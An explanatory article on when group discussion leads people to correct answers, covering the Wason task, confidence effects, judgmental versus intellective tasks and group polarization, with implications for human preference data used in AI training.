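# When exchanging arguments fails to lead to the truth: judgmental, political and moral questions, and what this means for human preference data

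## Why does exchanging arguments often lead people to the truth?

Argument exchange is discussion in which people give reasons for different answers to a question and assess one another's reasons. In a poll, by contrast, people learn what others think but not why. Psychologists usually study argument exchange in small groups by having each person solve a problem alone, letting the group discuss it, and comparing the answers before and after. Groups do best on intellective tasks, which are problems whose correct answer people can demonstrate within a shared logical, mathematical or verbal system. On these tasks, a single member with the right answer is often enough to convince everyone else, which researchers call "truth wins". Results are more mixed for discussions of politics and morals. This matters for artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems on preference data (human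 ratings, comparisons or statements about how a system behaves), and some procedures have people reflect or deliberate before giving their judgments.

### Reasons as a way past distrust

Much of this research is organised around the argumentative theory of reasoning, which the psychologist Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber proposed in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They proposed that the main function of reasoning is social, and that people reason to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate the arguments others produce. An older view, which goes back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, holds that reasoning exists to help a person think better alone. That view is hard to reconcile with decades of experiments in which people who reason alone fail simple logic problems and mostly find support for what they already believe.

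Listeners gain a great deal from what other people tell them, but a speaker can sometimes benefit by misleading them, and if listeners lost on balance they would stop listening. Humans therefore need ways to check what others tell them, which *Epistemic vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) describes as a suite of mental mechanisms. The paper is concerned more with other people's interests and honesty than with their competence. Listeners judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what they already believe. But a listener who rejects whatever does not fit will also reject true and useful news. A speaker can get round this with an argument, by offering premises the listener already accepts and showing that rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. The listener can then check the steps and does not have to trust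 the speaker.

If this is what reasoning is for, people should behave differently when they produce arguments and when they hear them. Someone who wants to convince others gains nothing by listing points for the other side, so the reasons people produce should be one-sided. People should also be lazy about preparing their reasons. In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier gives the example of a couple choosing a flat. Martin prefers Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter. Sarah replies that hers would be longer, and Martin points out that she goes to work only twice a week. He could have prepared that reply in advance, but she might have raised any of a dozen other objections, so it took less effort to wait. Listeners should be demanding, because they do not want bad arguments to sway them. But they also want to learn, so they should accept a good argument even when they dislike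 its conclusion.

Lazy reasoning is easy to observe on its own. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked how much the ball costs, most people answer ten cents, find a justification for that answer, and stop, though the correct answer is five cents.

The evolutionary part of the theory is hard to test directly. Mercier and Sperber concede that it may look like a "just so story", and that skill at assessing arguments would also fit other accounts of what reasoning is for. The evolutionary claim matters little here, because discussion can help people find right answers as long as they assess other people's reasons more critically than their own, however they came to do so.

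### The four-card problem

The best-known demonstration uses the Wason selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The task is to work out which cards one must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

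People tend to choose the A alone, or the A and the 2. The right answer is the A and the 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 2 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers. Few people see this on their own, but almost anyone can follow it once somebody points at the 7 and asks what would happen if it had a vowel on the back.

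Between 10 and 20% of people solve the task on their own. When David Moshman and Molly Geil had people discuss it in small groups in 1998, 70 to 80% solved it, according to *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014). Reviews often quote 75%.

Later experiments found the same effect, but smaller. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) lists one from 2007, in which 9% were correct alone and 50% in groups, and one from 2016, in which 20% were correct alone and 63% in groups. Typed chat seems to help even less. In *DeliData* (2021), a collection of 500 online discussions of the task, people answered alone, talked in groups of two to five, and then answered again. Fully correct answers rose from 11% to 33%. *What makes you change your mind?* (2022), a follow-up on the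 same data, reports that 64% of groups improved.

The arguments themselves seem to explain why groups often reach the right answer. Mercier and Sperber reject the explanation that groups just identify their cleverest member and copy, because the transcripts show that most people give up their answer only after they have seen why it was wrong. Cleverness would also be a poor guide to whom to copy, since general intelligence correlates only 0.33 with success on the task. Nor can copying explain why some groups reach the right answer although no member began with it. In those groups, each member had part of the answer and the discussion weeded out the mistakes. Greater effort in company is also an unlikely explanation, since groups usually fall short of what their members could achieve, and paying people for correct answers does little to improve their reasoning.

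### Arguments or confidence?

Confidence is a more serious rival explanation for why groups improve. In a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek, pairs of people worked on easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong adopted the wrong answer. If the most confident person is usually right and others follow that person, groups will improve without anyone weighing an argument.

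Trouche and colleagues separated the effect of arguments from the effect of confidence by using short printed justifications, with no tone of voice, no face and no phrase such as "it's obvious". They gave 42 students in Paris the bat-and-ball problem and two like it. After each answer, the student read a justification that an earlier participant had given, either for the right answer or for the tempting wrong one. Students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one 40 times and switched 18 times. Students with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one 35 times and never switched, though these cases came from only 23 people, so the true rate may not be exactly zero. This difference, in which arguments for the correct answer change more minds than arguments for a wrong one, is called the truth advantage.

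Their next experiment measured how confident people were in their answers to a logic problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that one cannot tell. Of 166 people who gave that answer, 65 switched after reading the argument for the right one, and 62 of them could then explain it correctly. None of the 19 people who had understood the problem switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer. People who were more confident in the wrong answer did not switch less often. In the more confident half, 42% switched, compared with 36% in the less confident half, a difference well within chance.

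To check whether people were persuaded by the argument's wording rather than its logic, Trouche and colleagues changed the question so that the same argument no longer held and "cannot be determined" became correct. Only one of 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded by the argument.

Confidence can have more influence in face-to-face discussion. Among 87 Swiss students, the share who solved the Linda problem rose from 22% when working alone to 63% after group discussion. Eleven groups had at least one member who had solved it beforehand, and all 11 finished with the right answer. In five of them, a single member persuaded others who had all agreed on a wrong answer. In four, a member who was right was not the most confident person in the group. The researchers excluded one other group, which had a member with the right answer but rejected it because a widow might count as neither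 married nor unmarried. If that group is counted as a failure, the right answer still won in 11 of 12 groups.

Eleven or twelve groups is a small sample, and Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which arguments had the best chance of mattering. In their experiment with ten-year-olds, the pattern did not hold for one problem. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but the tempting answer is €10. Only eight of the 13 groups that had a member with the right answer settled on it, and confident members often prevailed even when they were wrong. Trouche and colleagues suspect that the children who were right could work out the answer but could not explain why the other reasoning was wrong.

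### When switching answers raises accuracy

These experiments count how often people move from wrong to right and how often they move back. Both numbers matter, and so does the share who were right to begin with. Call that share p. The correction rate a is the share of wrong people who switch to the right answer, and the corruption rate b is the share of right people who switch to a wrong one. After discussion the share who are right is

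p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The left-hand term is the share of people who were right and stayed right, and the right-hand term is the share whom the discussion corrected. Accuracy therefore rises only if (1 − p)a is greater than pb.

| Right before (p) | Correction rate (a) | Corruption rate (b) | Stayed right | Newly right | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.285 | 0.350 | 0.635 |
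| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.720 | 0.040 | 0.760 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.350 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.650 |

The top row resembles a hard logic puzzle, where few people start out right and discussion more than doubles their number. In the row below it, people who start out wrong are twice as likely to switch as people who start out right, but accuracy still falls from 80% to 76%. Four times as many people started out right as wrong, so discussion would have helped only if a were more than four times b. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), on debates between AI systems, separates the same two rates for this reason.

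The last two rows have equal rates. If a and b both equal s, the formula becomes p + s(1 − 2p), so accuracy rises if fewer than half were right at the start and falls if more than half were. This is what happens on a yes-or-no question when people change their answers for reasons unrelated to the truth. So a gain from a low starting point does not by itself show a truth advantage. Equal rates of about 0.28 would produce the *DeliData* rise from 11% to 33%. Random switching is an unlikely explanation there, because four cards allow 16 different selections and a random change would seldom land on the right one, but we cannot rule it out from the before-and-after figures alone.

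A correction rate above the corruption rate is also not enough to show that arguments lead people to the truth. If 80% of a large group are right and each person has a one in four chance of copying someone chosen at random, 20% of the wrong people will switch to the right answer and 5% of the right people will switch to a wrong one, because there are more right people to copy. Accuracy will stay at 80%. The Paris experiment is informative because it compared right and wrong participants who had each received one argument against their own answer. None of the right participants switched, while 45% of the wrong ones did.

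### The conditions the theory sets

In Mercier and Sperber's theory, exchanging arguments helps because people evaluate each other's arguments, so the benefit depends on circumstances that make them do so. Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, states two of these circumstances: discussion improves performance when a group "has common incentives but also disagrees about something".

Disagreement matters because people look for flaws in conclusions they reject and accept ones they share without much checking. The theory also uses this to explain why like-minded groups grow more extreme. The effect appears even in logic problems. Massolo and colleagues had Argentinian students judge whether conclusions followed from their premises, either alone or in groups of three to five. Groups did better overall, but worse than individuals on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. One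 such argument starts from the premises that nobody is both a writer and an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and concludes that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the premises allow for every writer to be a famous woman. Out of two such items, individuals got 1.22 right on average and groups 0.99. Presumably nobody in the group doubted the conclusion, so nobody looked for the flaw.

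A shared interest in being right matters because someone who only wants to win has no reason to concede. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), Massolo and Traversi replaced the neutral conclusions of reasoning problems with ones for or against abortion. Groups still beat individuals overall, but their answers now fit the initial majority's view better than they fit "truth wins", the pattern in which one correct member convinces the rest. Massolo and Traversi suggest that members may have been defending their stance on abortion rather than the logic, though they call this highly speculative. Because 92% of participants were on the same side, the experiment cannot show whether groups followed the majority because members wanted to win or because few people opposed them.

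People must also be able to assess the arguments. Following the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis, Trouche and colleagues say that those who are wrong must know enough to recognise a correct solution when they hear it, and whoever is right must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A question's demonstrability is the degree to which this is possible. In a 1993 study by Levin and Druyan, schoolchildren discussed a physics problem that depended on the difference between standard and angular speed, which they had presumably never encountered, and their answers got worse. Trouche and colleagues think the children may still have been following the arguments. Given the concepts they had, the arguments for the wrong answer may have been stronger.

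## What changes when no answer can be proved?

In 1980, the psychologist Patrick Laughlin proposed a scale of group tasks that runs from intellective tasks, such as logic puzzles, to judgmental tasks. In a judgmental task, nobody can prove an answer to the others, and the group has done its job once it agrees. *Group Cognition* (Levine and Smith, 2013), a review of research on how groups think, places algebra near the intellective end, and jury verdicts and questions of attitude near the judgmental end. Most group tasks fall somewhere in between.

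### Four conditions for a proof

In 1986 Laughlin and Ellis listed four conditions that together make an answer demonstrable. The group must agree on a verbal or mathematical system for working it out, and must have enough information to derive it within that system. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer, and at least one member must know it and be able and willing to show that it is right.

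The Linda problem meets all four conditions. People normally agree that a person is either married or not, the problem supplies all the information needed, and the proof takes about two sentences that anyone can check. The Swiss group that had trouble classifying widows had the information and could follow the reasoning, but it lacked a shared system because its members did not all accept that a person is either married or not.

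People do not share a system for deciding, for example, whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. One person counts the hours saved in traffic, another counts the cost to low-paid workers who have to drive, and a third objects to cameras that record every car. Even if they all agreed to count only the hours, they would still lack information, since nobody knows how many drivers in this city would take the bus instead. If one of them had a good traffic forecast, the others could not tell it from a bad one by listening to it. That person might also own a shop in the centre and prefer to keep quiet about the forecast.

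A trial period would supply some of the missing information, and training would help people judge a forecast, but neither would settle how many saved hours justify a given cost to a low-paid driver.

Levine and Smith point out that demonstrability depends on the group members' abilities and motivation as well as on the task. A traffic engineer might quickly convince other engineers that a forecast contains a mistake but fail to convince a meeting of residents. The same question would be close to intellective for the engineers and close to judgmental for the residents.

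### How many people must already be right?

The easier it is to demonstrate that an answer is right, the fewer members need to have it before the group adopts it. Laughlin and Ellis found that one member is enough for problems such as algebra, where the answer is obvious once somebody states it ("truth wins"). For vocabulary, general knowledge and analogies, the right answer usually prevails only if a second member supports it ("truth-supported wins"), presumably because the others cannot check it themselves and treat the second person's agreement as confirmation. On judgmental tasks, where no answer can be proved, groups often adopt the answer most members favor ("majority wins").

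These rules produce different results from the same people. Suppose each of five members has a 0.2 chance of being right, independently of the others. Under "truth wins", the group succeeds if at least one member is right, which has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. The chance that exactly one is right is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 0.41. If a right answer needs a supporter, the group fails in those cases, and its chance of success falls to 0.26. If a right answer needs a majority, at least three members must be right, and the chance of that is 0.06.

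| Chance that each member is right | One right member is enough | Two are needed | Three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | more than 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

In every row, a group that follows "truth wins" does better than a single member, but a group that follows the majority does better only when its members are right more often than not. In the top row, one person chosen at random would be right more than three times as often as a group that follows the majority. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the votes are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. When each voter is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority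 less accurate.

The figures assume that a group always fails if no member has the right answer, although some groups in the Wason experiments pieced it together from partial answers. On a purely judgmental task, there may be no right answer. The last column then gives only the chance that a view held by some fraction of people will have a majority in a group of five. A view that one person in five holds would win about 6% of the time, whatever its merits.

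Some questions that argument can't settle at first become easier to settle as evidence accumulates. Laughlin ran card experiments in which the experimenter thought of a rule, such as "diamonds", and laid down a card that fitted it, such as the four of diamonds. Group members proposed rules, agreed on one and chose another card to test it. Since "diamonds" and "fours" both fit the four of diamonds, no argument could show which was right, and groups often tested the more popular rule. But later cards could refute a wrong rule, and never the right one, so if any member proposed the right rule, the group was very likely to adopt it eventually. Following the majority did little lasting harm because the experimenter kept supplying evidence. Juries and city councils can't count on getting more evidence in this way.

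### Logic, facts and ethics in a crowd

*Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) compared problems from different parts of the scale in a single experiment. The participants were 1,958 visitors to a science festival in 11 French towns, in 33 groups of about 20 to 200 people, and each group worked on one problem. People sat in a grid and wrote down an answer once a minute, for five minutes in silence and then for ten minutes while talking with their neighbours (at most eight each). The experimenters told them to aim for a consensus.

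Two of the problems were logical or mathematical. On the Linda problem, the share of correct answers rose from 12% to 84%. No group had started with more than 17% correct, and every group finished with at least 75%. On a version of the bat-and-ball problem with a baguette and a piece of candy, the share rose from 41% to 91%. At the end of the silent phase, most people were right in only two of the 13 groups that worked on these problems, but after discussion most were right in all 13.

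Seeing the neighbours' answers would probably not have been enough. In a 2017 experiment with groups of 11 to 25 people, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier let some groups talk and others only see one another's answers. The groups that talked improved faster.

Two further problems asked how many lifts there are in the Empire State Building (73) and how many goals players scored in the 2010 football World Cup (145). Accuracy on such a question can mean the average person's error or the error of the group's average, in which overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Discussion reduced the average person's error from 55 to 48 for the lifts and from 96 to 52 for the goals. The group's average improved in all six groups that estimated the lifts. It improved in two of the four groups that estimated the goals and got worse in the other two.

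Mercier and Claidière explain the difference by the kind of mistake people had made. Nearly everyone had guessed too few lifts, so when people raised their guesses the average moved closer to 73. On the World Cup question, discussion mainly moved extreme guesses toward the middle. This made those guesses more accurate but left the average about as far from the truth as before.

People can give reasons for an estimate even when they cannot prove it. A visitor who knew that the tournament had 64 matches could have argued that two or three goals a match would make between 128 and 192 in total. In nine of the ten groups with factual problems, people moved further towards the right answer than towards the group's initial average, and Mercier and Claidière conclude that arguments contributed to this. The evidence is only suggestive, because someone who drops a wild guess for a more typical one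 may also move towards the truth without hearing any argument.

The last two problems were ethical. Visitors decided how much money a person should receive for losing a little finger in an accident at work, or for finding earthworms in a restaurant meal. Mercier and Claidière had predicted that discussion would have no systematic effect on these problems, and used them as a control. They sorted the answers into types, such as a sum of money, a monthly allowance or the cost of medical treatment, and tracked how many people gave the type that had been most common before discussion. This measures whether people changed their answers, but not whether the new answers were better. Because the problems had no correct answer and raised other difficulties, Mercier and Claidière followed the reviewers' advice and put the results in a supplement, writing that "no strong conclusion can be drawn from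 them".

The experiment therefore gives strong support for discussion in large groups on logic questions and weaker support on the two factual questions, where the evidence comes from only ten groups. It leaves open whether discussion helps with ethical questions, which a later section covers using experiments on moral dilemmas.

### Estimates and separate groups

Averaging works well on estimates because different people make different mistakes. Discussion could spoil this by leading everyone to make the same mistake. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested this on a live audience of 5,180 people. A speaker on stage asked eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and gave people 20 seconds to answer each one. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on an answer to each. Finally,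 everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

The main analysis used the 280 groups in which all five members gave valid answers. The average of four group answers, which came from 20 people, had about half the error of the average of all 1,400 initial answers. Discussion also reduced individual members' errors by 31%. A second chance to think does not explain the gain, because the crowd's average improved by less than 3% on the four questions that nobody discussed.

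Discussion brought the answers of each group's five members closer together, but it moved the averages of different groups further apart. Navajas and colleagues took advantage of this by averaging the revised answers of five people from five different groups. That average was more accurate than the average of everyone's initial answers. The method depends on keeping the groups separate, so that one group's mistake does not spread to the rest.

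To test whether people reasoned together or used a shortcut, Navajas and colleagues simulated seven simple rules, including taking the median answer and giving more weight to confident members. The groups' real answers were more accurate than any of the rules would have produced. In a second experiment, 100 people in a laboratory rated from 0 to 10 how much various procedures had contributed to their group's answer. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" received 7.7 on average, and following whoever sounded more confident received between 6.0 and 6.9. People may overrate how much they reasoned, but the simulations also suggest that they did more than follow a simple rule. Confidence still appears to have played a large part.

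### When confidence takes the place of proof

Discussion helped less reliably in a 2021 study by Ike Silver, Barbara Mellers and a colleague, which Silver and Mellers described to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. People estimated quantities such as the diameter of Neptune, talked with a few others for two or three minutes, and estimated again. The group's average improved on some questions, stayed the same on others, and got much worse on the rest. Silver and Mellers wanted to know what predicts these different results.

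Groups were more likely to improve when their more accurate members were also their more confident ones, even after accounting for what members knew at the start. The researchers call this match between confidence and knowledge collective confidence calibration. Before the discussion, each member rated how confident they were in their estimate. Calibration depended on how members ranked within the group, so a group could be well calibrated with high or low confidence overall.

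An example shows why. Neptune is about 49,000 km across. Suppose four people guess 50,000, 25,000, 20,000 and 15,000 km, which averages 27,500. If the person who said 50,000 sounds surest and the others each move halfway towards that guess, the average rises to 38,750. If the person who said 15,000 sounds surest and the others each move halfway towards that guess, the average falls to 21,250. The group knows the same things in both cases, and the averages differ only because a different person sounds surest.

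Group members could not easily tell when discussion had failed to make them more accurate. According to Silver, groups became more confident after about 90% of discussions but more accurate after only 55% to 60%. People also said that the discussion had improved their answers. Silver and Mellers call this the "illusion of effective discussion", though Silver describes the name as tentative and the finding as preliminary. If the finding holds, a person's sense of having learned something from a discussion is weak evidence that they did.

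*Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025) studied political facts, on which people are often misinformed. In 2019, 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh judged whether 32 statements were true or false, including claims about unemployment and fact-checked claims by American politicians. They voted in groups of five that changed each round, and every member earned a dollar if the majority voted correctly. Some students voted without talking, while others could first exchange typed messages for up to three minutes.

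Groups that chatted were right 60% of the time, compared with 53% for those that only voted. But the effect of chatting depended on how many students had been right about a statement beforehand. Burdea and Woon classed a statement as easy if more than 60% of students had leaned toward the right answer and as hard if fewer than 40% had.

| Statements | Individual votes, no chat | Group decisions, no chat | Individual votes, chat | Group decisions, chat |
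|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

Chat made individual votes more accurate at every level of difficulty, but it made group decisions on easy statements less accurate. Burdea and Woon suggest that talking about an easy statement may introduce doubt and confusion. Majority rule also explains much of the pattern. If five people vote independently and each is right 77% of the time, their majority will be right 92% of the time, which matches the result without chat. If each is right 33% of the time, the majority should be right about 20% of the time, close to the observed 22%. With chat, the votes were no longer independent, and 65% to 70% of groups voted unanimously, compared with 15% to 20% of groups that did not talk. A unanimous group is no more accurate than its members, so group accuracy was roughly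 the same as individual accuracy. Groups therefore lost the benefit of combining separate opinions on easy statements, but avoided majorities that would usually have been wrong on hard ones.

Groups sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. One group discussed the false claim that the number of unauthorised immigrants in the United States had risen since 2007. Four members typed that they had said or thought it was true, and the discussion ended there. Every group that chatted about whether 90% of Americans wanted stronger background checks for gun buyers got it wrong, while every group that chatted about whether the 1896 Olympics took place in Rome correctly rejected the claim.

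Burdea and Woon found that a group was 28 percentage points more likely to be right if its most talkative member had leaned the right way beforehand, and 27 points more likely if its most confident member had. Each further member who had leaned the right way added only about 5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of messages that contained facts or arguments made no reliable difference to accuracy. These are correlations, and short typed messages leave little room for arguments. After the discussion, students' private beliefs were more accurate than those of students who had only voted, but only on the hard statements. Some of the better votes on easier statements may therefore have come from going along with the group.

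### Majorities and information that everyone already has

Levine and Smith give four possible reasons why a larger faction tends to win on judgmental tasks. It has more arguments to offer and more time to speak. It can reward people who agree and make things unpleasant for those who don't. People in a minority feel less sure of themselves and so may conform. Members who want to reach a decision may side with the larger faction because it is closer to one. Only the first reason involves the content of the arguments, and even that advantage comes partly from numbers, since ten people will usually think of more arguments than two, whichever side is right.

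Groups also prefer to discuss what everyone already knows. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", tasks in which each member's initial information favours the worse option but the group's combined information favours the better one. Suppose three people must choose between two job candidates. Six facts favour Anna and four favour Ben. All three know the four facts about Ben, but each knows only two of the facts about Anna, and no two people know the same ones. Each person therefore sees four reasons for Ben and two for Anna. To find out that Anna is the better candidate, they must share the facts that only one of them knows.

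Groups often fail to do this, partly because of chance. If each of three people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know will come up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a fact that only one knows 30% of the time. But groups also repeat shared facts more often once somebody has mentioned them, which chance cannot explain. Levine and Smith suggest that shared facts are easier to remember, seem more trustworthy because others can confirm them, and make the people who mention them appear more competent. Members may also prefer facts that support the choice they arrived with.

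A fact, like an answer, can be more or less demonstrable. Someone who can only say "I read that somewhere" has the same difficulty as someone whose answer can't be proved. In *Acceptance of Uncommon Information into Group Discussion* (1996), groups of four discussed an issue, and some groups could get written summaries of the facts during the discussion. Whether a group accepted a fact that not all its members knew depended partly on the combination of how familiar the topic was and whether members could show that the fact existed.

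Groups are less biased towards shared information when they know who is an expert on what, when a leader repeats facts that only one person has mentioned, and when they talk for longer. The bias also weakens when the experimenter presents the task as having a demonstrably correct answer. Part of the trouble with judgmental tasks may therefore be that people believe there is no correct answer to find, so they look for agreement instead.

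### What would count as a better answer?

Researchers who call a task judgmental may mean that the people in the room cannot prove the answer, that nobody can, or that there is no correct answer. These cases call for different standards for judging improvement.

Many disputes are about facts with a known answer, such as whether traffic fell in cities that already charge drivers. Most of Burdea and Woon's statements also have known answers. The people in the discussion may be unable to settle the matter, but someone with the records can. Discussion tracks the truth here if it leaves people with more right answers than before, and researchers can measure that directly by counting the people it corrected and the people it misled. A discussion that makes people more confident in a false answer has failed, however reasonable it seemed to them.

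Other questions may have an answer that nobody can demonstrate. A defendant either committed the crime or did not, but as Levine and Smith note, jurors often cannot prove a verdict correct to one another, and sometimes no further evidence exists. Similarly, nobody can check a forecast of how drivers would respond to a new charge unless the city introduces it. Tracking the truth still means being right more often, but nobody can count the right answers, so the evidence has to be indirect. Researchers can test the same procedure on similar questions whose answers they know. They can also give the same evidence to many groups and see how much the groups disagree, which limits how accurate they can be. If 70% of the groups convict and 30% acquit, at most 70% of them are right. Agreement does not establish that the groups are accurate, because they may all share the same error.

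Value questions may have no correct answer that discussion could approach. Examples are how to value a lost little finger and how many saved hours would justify a cost to low-paid drivers. Some philosophers believe that moral questions have true answers, in which case the answers exist but cannot be demonstrated. But people do not agree that such answers exist, so nobody can score a judgment against them. We can only ask whether the judgment is better informed, more consistent or more stable.

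- A judgment is better informed if the person knows more of the facts that they themselves consider relevant. Someone who sets compensation for a lost finger may want to know how it affects the victim's work.
- It is more consistent if it fits the person's other judgments. Someone who awards more for a finger than for a whole hand will probably want to revise one of the two sums.
- It is more stable if the person would give it again next month, or after hearing the same arguments in a different order.

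A judgment can meet one of these standards and fail another. New information may unsettle an opinion held for years, and a fanatic may be perfectly consistent and never waver. Someone can also become more consistent by giving up the better of two conflicting judgments, if one is better. Meeting all three standards is worthwhile because it shows that a judgment rests on more of what the person knows and cares about, but it does not show that the judgment is true. Agreement is not among the standards, because a group can reach it by following the majority or the most confident speaker.

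Many real questions have all of these problems. In a debate about charging drivers, people may disagree about what such charges did in other cities, what one would do in theirs, and how much each outcome matters. A discussion could correct their beliefs about other cities, leave them as uncertain as before about their own, and push everyone towards the majority's view of what is fair. A single before-and-after measure of support for the charge would combine these effects.

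## Why does reasoning alone or among the like-minded make views more extreme?

When everyone in a group already leans the same way, discussion usually makes them lean further. Ten residents who mildly oppose a charge for driving into the city centre will probably oppose it more strongly after an evening discussing it together. Psychologists call this group polarization. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) gives the standard definition, in which all members start on the same side of a neutral point and discussion moves the group's average further from that point. In politics, "polarization" usually means that two camps are moving apart, but a group can polarize in the psychologists' sense while its members come to agree more closely.

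### From risky shift to group polarization

The research began with James Stoner's 1961 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stoner gave people stories about an imaginary person choosing between a safe option with a fairly good outcome and a risky one with a very good outcome. Participants first chose their advice alone, then discussed the case in a group, and after the discussion they recommended taking more risk. This was surprising because earlier studies had suggested that groups settle near the average of their members' opinions.

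Researchers named the effect "risky shift" and tried to explain why groups might be reckless. One proposal, from Wallach, Kogan and Bem in 1964, was that people accept more risk when they share the responsibility for it, as Gould and Walker (2019) recount in *Group Polarization*. But in 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found a similar shift where nobody was taking a risk. French students who liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and their unfavourable view of Americans grew stronger. In 1972 Myers and Arenson showed that discussing the kind of story Stoner used strengthens whichever inclination the group had at the start, whether towards risk or caution. By 1995, when Brauer, Judd and Gliner published *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, more than 200 studies had found polarization in groups whose members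 leaned the same way.

### Pooling one-sided reasons

Persuasive arguments theory explains polarization by the reasons people know. Each person knows some of the possible reasons for and against a view, and leans towards the side for which they know more or better ones. In a discussion, people mostly mention reasons for the side they already favour. If they all favour the same side, each hears new reasons for it and few against it, and becomes more convinced.

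Suppose there are ten equally good reasons that bear on the driving charge, six for it and four against. Each member of a group knows three of the reasons for the charge, and together they know all six. They all know the same single reason against it. We can measure a person's leaning as the reasons for minus the reasons against, divided by all the reasons that person knows. Each member's leaning starts at (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. If they tell one another everything they know, each will have six reasons for and one against, a leaning of (6 − 1)/7 ≈ 0.71. Someone who knew all ten reasons would have a leaning of only (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. The members already favoured the charge more than the full set of reasons warrants, and the discussion widened the gap, although nobody said anything false or argued badly.

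The outcome depends on which reasons the members have in common. In each row below, every member starts with three reasons for the charge and one against.

| Reasons for the charge | Reasons against the charge | Leaning before | Leaning after sharing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| All know the same three | All know the same one | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Six between them | All know the same one | 0.5 | 0.71 |
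| Six between them | Four between them | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| All know the same three | Four between them | 0.5 | −0.14 |

In the bottom two rows, a like-minded group would become more moderate or even change sides if its members shared every reason they knew. But they would have to mention reasons against their own view. If the members in the third row mention only reasons for the charge, each will end up knowing all six of those and the one reason against it that they started with, and the leaning will be 0.71 again.

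Experiments support the theory. Brauer and colleagues cite studies in which people's views shifted after they encountered new arguments without learning what anyone else thought. In an experiment by Hinsz and Davis (*Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, 1984), both the number of arguments and their persuasiveness affected the shift.

### Keeping up with the group

According to social comparison theory, views polarize because people want others to think well of them. Gould and Walker describe two versions of the theory. In one, people underestimate how many others share their opinion and tone it down at first, then say what they thought all along once they find that the others agree. In the other, people like to be a little ahead of the group in the direction it admires. Someone who thought she was greener than most people discovers that everyone in the room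 is as green as she is, and takes a stronger position to stay ahead. The others do the same, so the group's average shifts in that direction. Brauer and colleagues support the theory with experiments in which people became more extreme after seeing only the spread of other people's answers, with no discussion.

Self-categorisation theory, which the psychologist John Turner and colleagues set out in 1987, offers a further explanation. It holds that people who see themselves as members of a group move towards the position they consider most typical of it. That position is close to other members' views and far from outsiders' views, so it need not be the group's average.

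For example, four people might rate their support for a charge at 1, 2, 3 and 3 on a scale from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly for), an average of 2.25. The outsiders they have in mind are all opposed, with an average of −2. A member's typicality is their average distance from the outsiders divided by their average distance from the other members. This is 1.8 for the person at 1, 4 for the person at 2, and 5 for the two people at 3. The theory therefore predicts that the group will move towards 3, which is more extreme than its average. If the outsiders were instead enthusiasts at +5, the person at 2 would be the most typical, and the group would become slightly more moderate. Neither of the other theories predicts that the choice of outsiders would matter like this. Gould and Walker report that polarization is less likely when members do not feel that they share an identity, which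 fits the theory but doesn't test its arithmetic.

### Which explanation is right?

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether arguments alone could explain polarization. Sanders and Baron held that social comparison gives people the motive to shift their views and that arguments make the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977) that persuasive arguments were enough to explain it.

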